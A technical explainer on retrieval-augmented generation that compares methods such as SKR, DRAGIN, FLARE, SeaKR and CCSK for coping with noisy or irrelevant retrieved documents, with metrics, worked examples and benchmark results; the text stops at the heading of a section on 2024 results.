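# Self-reflective and corrective retrieval (CRAG, DRAGIN, SKR) as defences against noisy documents, and when they fail

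## What goes wrong when a language model reads bad documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and gives the results to a language model along with the user's question. On its own, a language model relies on what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. With RAG, an operator can correct or extend the system's knowledge by changing the document collection, without retraining the model. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Sharma, 2025) lists open-ended question answering, biomedical reasoning and summarising long texts among RAG's main uses.

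When a search returns the wrong text, the model often bases its answer on that text anyway. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups published defences, including SKR, DRAGIN, CRAG and Self-RAG, which skip needless searches or check the text a search returns.

### From question to answer

A retriever first finds documents for the user's question. Some retrievers match words. Others, called dense retrievers, turn the question and every document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's. Lewis and colleagues split all of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ranked them with a dense retriever. The system keeps only the k highest-ranked documents, the "top-k", where k is commonly between three and ten. It combines them with the question into a single text, the prompt. The generator, a language model, then writes the answer as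 a continuation of the prompt. Plain RAG passes all the retrieved documents to the generator without checking them.

Researchers usually write the scheme as

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(d_i \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d_i)$$

where x is the question, y an answer and d_i the i-th document. The first factor is the retriever's score for the document, and the second is the generator's probability of giving that answer after reading it. In this formula a low-scoring document can contribute only a little. The usual practice of pasting all k documents into one prompt loses that protection: apart from their order, nothing marks the poor documents as poor.

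The generator can also answer from memory, meaning the facts stored in its weights. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. Memory can also be better than the documents. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about German Shepherds. OpenAI's InstructGPT correctly answered unaided that the breed often serves as guide dogs, but it got the question wrong when the prompt included retrieved passages, all of them about the right subject.

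Bad documents have also lowered the scores of stronger models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 reasoning models on Musique, whose questions require facts from several passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 on clean input and 85.0 with a random document added, but only 37.4 when the added text was written by another model to resemble the question's subject without helping to answer it. The drop was smaller in other tests. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0 to 67.2 under the same treatment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points on another question set, SealQA.

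### Four kinds of noise

A supporting document contains the correct answer or evidence for it. Every other document in the prompt is noise, and the noise ratio is the share of documents that are noise. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for RAG systems, divides noise into four kinds.

Distracting noise is text that is on the right topic but states a wrong answer. The correct answer to "Who sings with Shaggy on It Wasn't Me?" is Rikrok. One passage in the prompt credited the vocals to Sean Paul, and the system answered Sean Paul.

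Low-quality noise is on topic but has wrong details, very little information, or leftover web formatting. For example, a system was asked who plays the male lead in *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The correct answer is Matthias Schoenaerts, but the system answered Tom Hardy after reading a passage that said Hardy had been offered the part. This example is close to distracting noise, since the passage comes close to stating a wrong answer.

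Inconsequential noise is accurate and on topic but does not help answer the question. In one example, a system was asked when Catholic churches were allowed back in England. The correct answer is 1850, but the system answered 1534 after reading an accurate passage stating that England remained Catholic until 1534.

Irrelevant noise is text that has nothing to do with the question, such as a passage about the rivers on Zimbabwe's borders given to the model with the question about Shaggy.

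In the Shaggy, casting and church cases, the prompt also contained a document supporting the right answer, but the generator gave the wrong one. A better search that found such a document would therefore not have been enough.

Irrelevant noise did the least damage in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the amount of damage depends on the model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Musique by about two points, but lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 60.0 to 45.0. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark that measures how certain RAG systems are of their answers, added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones. Accuracy held up on a task that the model already did well without help and fell sharply on two others. However, *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of reading among look-alike documents, cites earlier work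 in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

### On topic, containing an answer, and true

People who call a retrieved document "good" or "relevant" may mean that it is on topic, that it contains a definite answer, or that what it states is true. A supporting document has all three properties, and each kind of noise lacks a different set of them.

| Document | On topic | Contains an answer | True |
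|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | yes | yes | yes |
| Distracting | yes | yes, a wrong one | no |
| Low-quality | yes | seldom | often not |
| Inconsequential | yes | no | yes |
| Irrelevant | no | no | usually |

A retriever's ranking measures the first column. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Distracting Effect* that improving this ranking can make the remaining noise worse. They gave a model one passage that lacked the answer, told it to decline when the answer was missing, and measured the probability that it answered anyway. The model was more likely to answer when the retriever had ranked the useless passage higher. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, raised the probability further for useless passages in the top five. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong passage that gets past two relevance checks must look very much like a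 right one. They call every useless passage of this kind distracting, even if all of it is true. Zhang and colleagues use the word only for passages that state a wrong answer. Their definition is more helpful for judging filters, because a filter that looks for an answer will stop the passage about 1534 but let through the one about Sean Paul.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the second column precisely. A set of documents is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, applying this test without being shown the correct answer, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The definition deliberately allows the answer to be false, because a running system has no correct answer to check against.

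This limits every document filter, meaning every rule that decides which retrieved text reaches the generator. A filter that looks only at a question and a document can check whether they match, but to check whether the document is true it needs something else, such as a second document, the model's memory or knowledge of the source. Checking the finished answer against the document does not help, because the answer "Sean Paul" agrees with the passage that names Sean Paul whether or not the passage is true. A true document can also become false over time. *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to decline, uses "Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world" as one of its misleading documents, and that sentence was correct until the Burj Khalifa opened in 2010.

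### Where a system can defend itself

There are four points between the question and the finished answer at which a system can act against noise.

- Before searching: SKR, the method of Wang and colleagues, judges from the question alone whether the model needs documents.
- During writing: DRAGIN, from Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, starts a search when the model becomes unsure of an important word.
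- After the documents arrive: CRAG, from Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, has a small model, the retrieval evaluator, score each document's relevance to the question.
- While answering: in Self-RAG, from Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, the generator has learned to grade passages and its own sentences; in Chain-of-Note, from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, it writes a note on each document before it answers.

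SKR and DRAGIN are triggers that decide whether or when to search, before any document has been retrieved. Su and colleagues want a trigger because a needless search takes time and can bring in noise. But a trigger cannot distinguish Rikrok's passage from Sean Paul's. The model either receives whatever the search returns or relies on its memory. CRAG does examine the documents, but it scores them on the first column of the table. A model that grades documents while answering can check them against its memory, which is the one ready means of noticing a false statement, but the noise may already be misleading that same model. The methods can also be combined, and Yan and colleagues ran CRAG on top of both Self-RAG and plain RAG.

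### Reading the scores

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which are exact match, F1 and accuracy. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, where precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer and recall is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Accuracy, for models that reply in whole sentences, usually means that the accepted answer appears somewhere in the reply. If the accepted answer is "Rikrok", the reply "It was Rikrok" fails exact match, gets an F1 of 0.5 and counts as correct under accuracy.

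| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rikrok | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The singer is Rikrok | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| It was Sean Paul, not Rikrok | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Sean Paul | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match is strict even for people. In *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, losing marks mostly for extra or missing words. Accuracy is too lenient, as the third reply shows. Instead of matching words, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each reply for correctness on a scale from 0 to 5, and they converted the marks to percentages. Scores from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

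The rejection rate is the share of questions on which a model abstains, or declines to answer. Abstaining is right when neither the documents nor the model's memory hold the answer, and models of 2023 were poor at it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023), the best rejection rate in English was 45% when every document in the prompt was noise. But a model that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose correct answers, since Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time in such cases. The rejection rate is therefore only meaningful alongside the correctness score. Without any documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8 for correctness in Zhang and colleagues' test and abstained on 14.8% of questions, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 16.3 and abstained on 65.6%. Llama lost roughly 48 points to wrong or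 incomplete answers and Qwen about 18, so Qwen is safer where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Each such score should be compared with that of plain RAG, using the same model and documents, and with the no-retrieval baseline, the accuracy of the same model answering from memory alone. Papers on retrieval tend to stress the gain over plain RAG, which can hide how little a method improves on the model alone. In Yu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 on TriviaQA, Chain-of-Note raised accuracy from plain RAG's 70.6 to 74.6, but GPT-4 scored 74.2 without any documents. The notes made up for the harm done by retrieval, and the two together added only 0.4 points. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 54.0 without documents, 61.8 with plain RAG and 63.8 with Chain-of-Note, so retrieval added 7.8 points and the notes another 2.0.

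In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8 without retrieval. With plain RAG, it scored 84.1 when all the documents were supporting ones and 18.0 when all were noise. Comparing a defence with only one of these baselines can mislead. A defence that raised the score on noise to 30 would be well ahead of plain RAG but still worse than no retrieval. One that scored 60 on supporting documents would far exceed the model's score without retrieval, while rejecting useful documents that plain RAG uses.

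## Deciding from the question whether to retrieve: SKR

A model using plain RAG and the same model without documents usually get different questions right. SKR (Self-Knowledge guided Retrieval augmentation) tries to pick the better of the two for each question before searching. Wang and colleagues built it around self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does and does not know. Models had little of this ability in 2023, so SKR keeps a record of how the model did on earlier questions and uses it to predict the outcome on a new one.

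### Sorting the training questions

SKR needs a set of training questions with correct answers. The generator answers each question twice. The first prompt contains the question and four worked examples, and the second adds the three passages that a dense retriever ranks highest in Wikipedia. SKR scores both answers with a measure such as exact match and drops the question if both are wrong. Otherwise, it labels the question "known" if the answer without passages scores at least as well as the answer with them, and "unknown" if the passages improved the score.

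Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, had Llama 3.1-8B answer 500 questions from Natural Questions with and without retrieved documents. It got 44.6% right from memory and 49.6% with documents. Choosing the better option for each question would have given 60.8%. The shares in the table, calculated from these three scores, give an idea of how common each outcome is.

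| From memory | With documents | SKR's label | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | known | 33.4% |
| right | wrong | known | 11.2% |
| wrong | right | unknown | 16.2% |
| wrong | wrong | dropped | 39.2% |

SKR counts a tie as known, so the label "known" means only that the documents did not help. It drops questions that the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval, about two in five here. Users will still ask questions like these, and SKR must then choose a label without having seen a similar example. Its choice cannot change the accuracy score, but it can change the kind of wrong answer, because a model that would have abstained without the documents may use them to give a wrong answer.

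Unanswerable questions are the extreme case. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

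### Four ways to predict the label

The simplest predictor is direct prompting, which doesn't use the labels. The prompt gives the model the question and adds "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" A "yes" starts a search. Wang and colleagues tried five wordings with InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. When the model replied that it needed no help, its answers were correct 72% to 73% of the time across the wordings. In the main experiment, it scored 72.57% on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning and no retrieval. If the two figures are comparable, the model's stated confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct.

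In-context learning puts a few labelled questions into the prompt as examples, followed by the new question. Each known question has the reply "No, I don't need additional information", and each unknown one has "Yes, I need additional information". The prompt has room for only a small part of the labelled set, and the generator's reply can change with the choice and order of the examples. Like direct prompting, the method requires an extra call to the generator for every question.

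A classifier can learn from the whole labelled set. Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model, to read a question and output a probability for each of the two labels. The generator has no part in deciding whether to retrieve.

The nearest-neighbour predictor needs no training beyond the labels. SimCSE, an existing model for comparing sentences, turns each question into a list of numbers. For a new question, SKR finds the k training questions whose numbers are closest, with k between 3 and 10 depending on the size of the dataset. Suppose that ℓ of these k neighbours are known, and that the whole training set has m known and n unknown questions. SKR lets the model answer from memory if

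$$\frac{\ell}{k-\ell} \geq \frac{m}{n}$$

and searches otherwise. Take a training set with 600 known and 400 unknown questions, and k = 5. The right-hand side is 600/400 = 1.5. With three known neighbours the left-hand side is 3/2 = 1.5, which is just enough, so the model answers from memory. With two it is 2/3, or about 0.67, so the system searches.

In this example a simple majority vote would give the same result, but the two rules differ when the training set is lopsided. With 900 known and 100 unknown questions, a majority vote would almost never search, whereas SKR searches unless all five neighbours are known. With 200 known and 800 unknown, SKR skips the search if even one neighbour is known. SKR therefore skips the search when the new question's neighbours are known at least as often as training questions overall.

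An odd consequence of this appears if we assume that similarity is uninformative and the five neighbours are drawn at random from the training set.

| Known / unknown questions | Known neighbours needed to skip the search | Questions searched, with random neighbours | Labelled questions that documents help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 5 of 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 600 / 400 | 3 of 5 | 32% | 40% |
| 200 / 800 | 1 of 5 | 33% | 80% |

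If neighbouring questions were uninformative, SKR would search most often on the set where documents help least. It therefore works only to the extent that similar questions share a label.

Similar training questions sometimes clearly show whether a new question needs a search. One test item asked whether *In a Roman Osteria* is a 19th-century work of art. The three nearest training questions asked the same about *Cleopatra and Caesar*, *Boulevard des Capucines* and *Bulb Fields*. InstructGPT had answered all three wrongly from memory and all three correctly with passages from Wikipedia. From memory, for example, it took *Boulevard des Capucines* for a street. SKR therefore searched, and the model correctly answered that Carl Bloch painted the work in 1866. Without the search, it had explained that an osteria is a place to eat. This is an easy case for the method, because all four questions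 follow nearly the same template.

### Results on the models of 2023

Wang and colleagues tested SKR with two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). They used five datasets: TemporalQA (dates and the order of events), CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), TabularQA (true-or-false statements drawn from Wikipedia's information boxes), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and TruthfulQA. The table gives average scores for methods that all prompt the model with examples of step-by-step reasoning.

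| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 65.48 | 67.89 |
| Always retrieving | 66.36 | 67.77 |
| SKR, direct prompting | 65.77 | 67.92 |
| SKR, in-context examples | 67.17 | 69.32 |
| SKR, BERT classifier | 66.80 | 70.33 |
| SKR, nearest neighbours | 68.15 | 70.62 |

Nearest neighbours came out best of the four predictors with both models. Direct prompting was slightly worse than always retrieving with InstructGPT and slightly better with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues put the gains of the nearest-neighbour version at 4.08% over memory and 2.91% over always retrieving for InstructGPT, and at 4.02% and 4.20% for ChatGPT. These percentages are relative to the baseline's score. In points, the four gaps run from 1.8 to 2.9. (The InstructGPT averages in fact give a relative gain of 2.70% over always retrieving, not 2.91%.)

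About half of SKR's lead over always retrieving could have been achieved without a decision for each question. Retrieval helped both models on TemporalQA and TabularQA, where the questions ask for specific facts, and hurt both on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA. Turning retrieval on or off for each whole dataset, whichever scored better, would have averaged 67.2 with InstructGPT and 69.4 with ChatGPT. Deciding question by question added another 0.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair to SKR because the setting for each dataset is chosen after seeing the test scores, but most operators know roughly what sort of questions their system gets.

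Some of the test sets were also small. TruthfulQA had 113 test questions, so the lead of InstructGPT with SKR over always retrieving, 74.34 to 69.03, was six questions. On StrategyQA, which had 229, its lead over memory alone was one question.

A more direct test of the predictors uses only the questions that the model answered correctly either with documents or without them, but not both. Random guessing would pick the better option half the time. The nearest-neighbour rule picked it 55% of the time on StrategyQA and 78% on TruthfulQA, with the other datasets in between. Direct prompting fell below 50% in some cases, which is worse than guessing.

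### What SKR cannot do

Once SKR has decided to search, it works exactly like plain RAG, so its only protection against noise is to avoid some searches.

SKR also gives no protection where the model most needs it. It retrieves documents for questions that the model probably cannot answer from memory, and on those questions the model is least likely to notice a false statement. If the model doesn't know who sings with Shaggy, SKR will retrieve documents, and the model won't know enough to reject the passage that names Sean Paul. SKR protects best when the model already knows the right answer, as in the German Shepherd example.

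SKR also needs labelled questions that resemble the ones in use. Accuracy on TabularQA and CommonsenseQA rose steadily as Wang and colleagues increased the training data from 10% to 100% of the set. Not every operator has thousands of questions with checked answers. The nearest-neighbour rule also cannot detect when a question is unlike anything in the record, because it always finds k nearest neighbours, however distant.

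Finally, the labels are specific to one model, one retriever and one document collection. A newer generator will know more, which turns some unknown questions into known ones, while a better retriever turns some known questions into unknown ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with scientific articles or web passages, scores on TabularQA dropped sharply, while those on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA hardly changed. After any such switch, the operator has to compute the labels again, which for TabularQA's 11,000 training questions means generating 22,000 answers and running 11,000 searches.

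*SKILL-RAG* (2025), a later method for training a model on its self-knowledge, raises the different objection that SKR depends on external models and sources and does not really use the language model's own abilities. This is fair of the BERT classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule, which decide whether to retrieve without querying the generator. But the labels they learn from record the generator's own successes and failures, and when Wang and colleagues queried the generator directly, the results were worse.

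### How much a better decision could gain

Marina and colleagues tested how well a system can use the question alone to decide whether to search. They computed 27 features in seven groups, most of them from the question, such as how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the entities it names, how rare its words are, and whether it asks for a comparison or a count. A small classifier made the decision from these features, without labelled neighbours at run time or an extra call to the language model.

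The classifiers were compared with always searching, never searching, and an ideal system that searches exactly when the model would otherwise be wrong. On six datasets, the ideal system scored 4.8 to 12.6 points higher than the better of the two fixed policies. The best classifier using a single group of question features beat that policy by at most 1.0 point, and on three of the datasets it brought no improvement. Some of the gap is probably out of reach for any method, since a model sometimes guesses right by luck, but the possible gain is still much larger than what question features have achieved.

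### Measuring the model's uncertainty: SeaKR

*SEAKR* (Yao et al., 2024) uses the model's internal states to decide when to search. It has the model continue the same prompt 20 times and each time saves the internal state at the end of the text, a long list of numbers from the middle layer. The 20 lists are nearly alike if the model gives much the same answer every time, and spread out if it is guessing. SeaKR multiplies every pair of lists together to form a Gram matrix and uses its determinant, which measures the spread, as an uncertainty score. Two phrasings of the same answer do not count as a disagreement because SeaKR compares internal states. The system searches when the score passes a threshold, which Yao and colleagues set on a sample of Natural Questions.

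SeaKR then uses the same score to choose a document. In one example, the question was whether the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky lived longer than Philip Saville. The model's draft gave Jodorowsky a wrong date of birth, and the model was uncertain enough to trigger a search. The top-ranked passage was an interview without his date of birth. The second-ranked passage gave the date and reduced the model's uncertainty the most, so SeaKR kept it.

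With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, SeaKR reached an F1 of 36.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, against 30.0 for DRAGIN. Choosing among the retrieved passages contributed more to SeaKR's performance than deciding when to search. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step, F1 fell by 2.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.5 on HotpotQA (another set of multi-step questions) and 0.3 on Natural Questions. When they made it use the search engine's first passage, F1 fell by 2.8, 1.5 and 1.1 points. SeaKR's selection still doesn't check whether a passage is true, since one that confidently names Sean Paul could reduce the model's uncertainty as much as one that names Rikrok.

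SeaKR needs access to the model's internal states, so it does not work with models available only through an API. It also makes many model calls. In Marina and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1-8B, it made 14.6 calls per question on Natural Questions and scored 40.6, lower than never searching (44.6) and always searching (49.6). It averaged one search per question on that dataset, the maximum SeaKR allows for simple questions, so the trigger was not saving any searches. It did better on TriviaQA, scoring 65.6 against 63.6 for never searching. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), a comparison of 35 methods, also found that simple uncertainty measures often match complex ones.

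### Grading a draft answer: CCSK

*CCSK* (Lu, Lv and Chen, 2025) keeps SKR's comparison with past questions and also assesses the model's draft answer. One part of CCSK finds the five most similar past questions and calculates the share that needed a search. If even the closest is too different from the new question, CCSK searches by default, which fixes SKR's inability to recognise unfamiliar questions. Another part predicts the draft's quality from its length, the variety of its words, its content and its similarity to the question. A third part weighs the two results to decide whether to search.

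Lu and colleagues used Llama 3 on two sets of questions, with roughly 430 and 300 test questions. The table gives F1.

| Method | WebQuestions | ComplexQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 59.13 | 61.72 |
| Always retrieving | 56.02 | 63.80 |
| SKR, nearest neighbours | 58.71 | 64.62 |
| CCSK | 61.14 | 66.18 |

On WebQuestions, SKR did slightly worse than never searching. CCSK beat both fixed policies on both datasets, by at least two points. The memory-only baseline on ComplexQuestions may be unreliable, because its scores (54.85 exact match, 61.72 F1) are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for ChatGPT on TemporalQA. If Lu and colleagues took them from there, that row compares different models on different questions. CCSK also gives up SKR's main saving in computation, because the model has to write an answer before the system can decide whether to search.

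### Leaving the decision to the model

Many recent systems give the model a search tool and let it decide when to use it, which is a new form of direct prompting. Xie and colleagues found that these models often keep searching after it stops helping, and that poor documents make this worse. When six models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, their average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but a combined measure of text processed and searches made per correct response rose 3.6 times.

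They also tried a prompt that makes the model assess whether a question can be answered before it answers. The model correctly abstained on 61.5% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by 1.5 points. This is a better result than direct prompting gave in 2023, though the task was easier because the model had to recognise a question that has no answer, whereas SKR's prompt asked it to recognise a gap in its own memory.

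### When users reword the question

A trigger should make the same decision however a question is worded. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested this on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They produced six variants of each question: more casual, harder to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, with spelling errors, and with grammatical errors. Twelve volunteers also paraphrased 600 of the questions, producing two versions of each. The benchmark has about 22,000 queries.

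They ran DRAGIN and Search-o1 on it. In Search-o1, a reasoning model writes its own search queries as it works. They left out methods that use a separate classifier, including SKR. The generators were Llama 3.1-8B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

With the 32-billion-parameter model, at least one of the volunteers' two rewrites changed the decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Randomness in the model's output explains little of this. On SQuAD, the rate was still 44.6% when Jang and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely words, which removes nearly all of that randomness.

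Accuracy fell too. These are the scores for QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, averaged over three runs. The volunteers reworded only 100 of the 500 questions, so the scores in the middle column are less certain.

| Method | Original | Volunteers' rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 28.6 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| DRAGIN | 31.8 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Search-o1 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |

Plain RAG doesn't decide whether to search, but spelling errors still lowered its score by 11.9 points, compared with 9.5 for DRAGIN and 13.2 for Search-o1. Much of the loss must therefore come from the search itself or from the generator's trouble with the misspelled question, and making the decision to search more consistent would not fix it.

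In methods that search several times, small differences also grow from one search to the next. One question asked which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. The volunteer's version contained a typing error. The model's first two searches were almost the same as for the original, but by the fourth it was looking for a Korean film director, and it missed the evidence it needed.

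SKR searches only once, so it avoids this drift. But it decides only from the question's wording, and rewording a question can change which training questions are nearest. The nearest neighbours of the question about *In a Roman Osteria* used almost the same sentence. A user who asked "is that osteria painting from the 1800s?" might get different neighbours and a different decision. Ordinary users may well vary their questions more than the volunteers in Jang and colleagues' study, who all had research experience in language processing or a related field and saw the correct answer while they wrote.

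## Deciding during writing when to retrieve: DRAGIN

SKR decides whether to retrieve only once, before the model has written anything, but sometimes it becomes clear what information is missing only partway through the answer. For example, a question might ask how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The model has to name the arena before the system can look up its capacity, and a search on the question alone may return pages about the team that do not give the number. DRAGIN lets the model start writing, measures how unsure it is of each word, and searches when the uncertainty is too high.

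### FLARE, the earlier method

DRAGIN builds on FLARE, a method from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. FLARE uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model writes. It works sentence by sentence:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, a threshold that the operator sets, the system keeps the draft.
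3. Otherwise, the system uses the draft as a search query, leaving out the least probable tokens.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the search results in its prompt. The system discards documents from earlier searches so that the prompt stays within the model's length limit.

With θ = 0 FLARE never searches, and with θ = 1 it searches for every sentence.

Leaving out improbable tokens in step 3 keeps the model's own errors out of the query. Suppose the draft states that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university. Without the doubtful name, the query is about where Biden studied. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA, this step raised exact match from 48.8 to 51.0.

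The FLARE experiments used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and at most 500 questions from each dataset. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model scored 28.2 from memory, 39.4 with plain RAG and 51.0 with FLARE. On StrategyQA, plain RAG lowered the score from 72.9 to 68.6, while FLARE raised it to 77.3. The experiments also varied θ to test how often the system should search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score stopped rising once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences, and on StrategyQA it fell beyond 50%. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other tasks, a dialogue dataset with short replies and a set of open-ended questions that need long explanations.

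FLARE assumes that a low token probability means the model lacks knowledge. But a token can be improbable merely because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, and a wrong token can be very probable.

### How DRAGIN decides to search

Su and colleagues designed DRAGIN to deal with the first failure. In the arena question, FLARE searched after the first sentence because four of its words, "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank", fell below the threshold. Two of these words were already in the question. DRAGIN therefore also takes into account how much the rest of the text depends on a token and whether the token carries any meaning. The score of the token at position i is the product of three numbers:

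$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

The first is the entropy of the model's choice at that position,

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log p_i(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary and p_i(v) is the probability of writing v at position i. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token, and it grows as the model spreads the probability over more candidates.

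The second number comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1. DRAGIN looks at the weights in the model's last layer and takes the largest weight that any later token gives to token i:

$$a_{\max}(i) = \max_{j>i} A_{j,i}$$

A high value means that at least one later token relied heavily on this one. DRAGIN can compute the value only after the model has written past the token, so it lets the model write ahead and then goes back to the point where retrieval was needed.

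The third number, s_i, is 0 for stopwords such as "the" and "of" and 1 for every other token. DRAGIN searches when any token's score exceeds the threshold θ. Su and colleagues set θ separately for each model and dataset, at values from 0.6 to 1.5.

Two invented cases use a threshold of 0.6. In both, a model is asked who sings with Shaggy on "It Wasn't Me" and has reached the name in its answer.

| | Entropy | Largest later attention | Stopword factor | Score | Search? |
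|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wavers between several singers | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | yes |
| The model is nearly certain of Sean Paul | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 | no |

If the logarithms are natural, a model split evenly between about seven names has an entropy of 2.0, and a model that gives one name a probability of about 98% and another 2% has an entropy of 0.1. In the second case the answer is wrong and the rest of the text depends on it just as much, but DRAGIN does not search. Higher attention would not trigger a search, because an attention weight cannot exceed 1. Under the published formula, a token's score therefore cannot exceed its entropy, and a token with an entropy below the threshold never triggers a search. DRAGIN therefore still misses confident errors, the second failure of FLARE.

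### Building the query and resuming the answer

FLARE builds its query from the latest sentence, although the words that matter may be further back. DRAGIN again uses attention, ranking all tokens before the one that triggered the search, including those in the question, by the attention weight the model gave them when it wrote that token. It keeps the top 25 or 35 and forms the query from the corresponding words in their original order.

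In the arena example, Llama-2 wrote that the team played in the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and then that the building had a seating capacity of 4,250. The score exceeded the threshold at "4,250". The tokens with the most attention formed the query "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", and the top passage described an arena with a capacity of 4,000, of which 3,677 seated. The model then gave the correct answer, 3,677. FLARE dropped its four doubtful words, leaving the query "The arena where the Maineiacs played their games is the Colisée". That query retrieved an unhelpful passage, and the model answered incorrectly.

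After a search, DRAGIN cuts the answer off just before the token that triggered the search. The new prompt contains the top three passages, the instruction "Please answer the question based on the external knowledge", the question, and the answer up to the cut. The model continues from there. If a later token triggers another search, three new passages replace the old ones. This keeps the prompt short, but a useful fact in the old passages is lost unless the model has already included it in the answer.

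DRAGIN keeps the text before the cut. If the model had confidently named the wrong arena, the name would have remained in the answer and probably entered the query, and the search would have found the capacity of the wrong building. FLARE has the same weakness, because it removes only low-confidence tokens.

### What happens to the retrieved passages

DRAGIN does not check the passages it retrieves. It puts the three highest-ranked into the prompt whether or not they are relevant or true, with an instruction to rely on them. As with SKR, this leaves the model unprotected just when it is least able to spot a false statement.

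Irrelevant passages can do harm as well. Su and colleagues describe a question about the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. DRAGIN searched at the right moment, to identify the university. One of the three passages it retrieved was about the University of Kansas, and the other two were about the largest private employer in the Kansas City area and the area's population. The smaller Llama model did not answer correctly, although the passage it needed was in the prompt. Su and colleagues blame the model's difficulty with long prompts and suggest that future work improve how models handle them. Another remedy would be a document filter that removes the two useless passages before the model reads them.

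### The results of 2024

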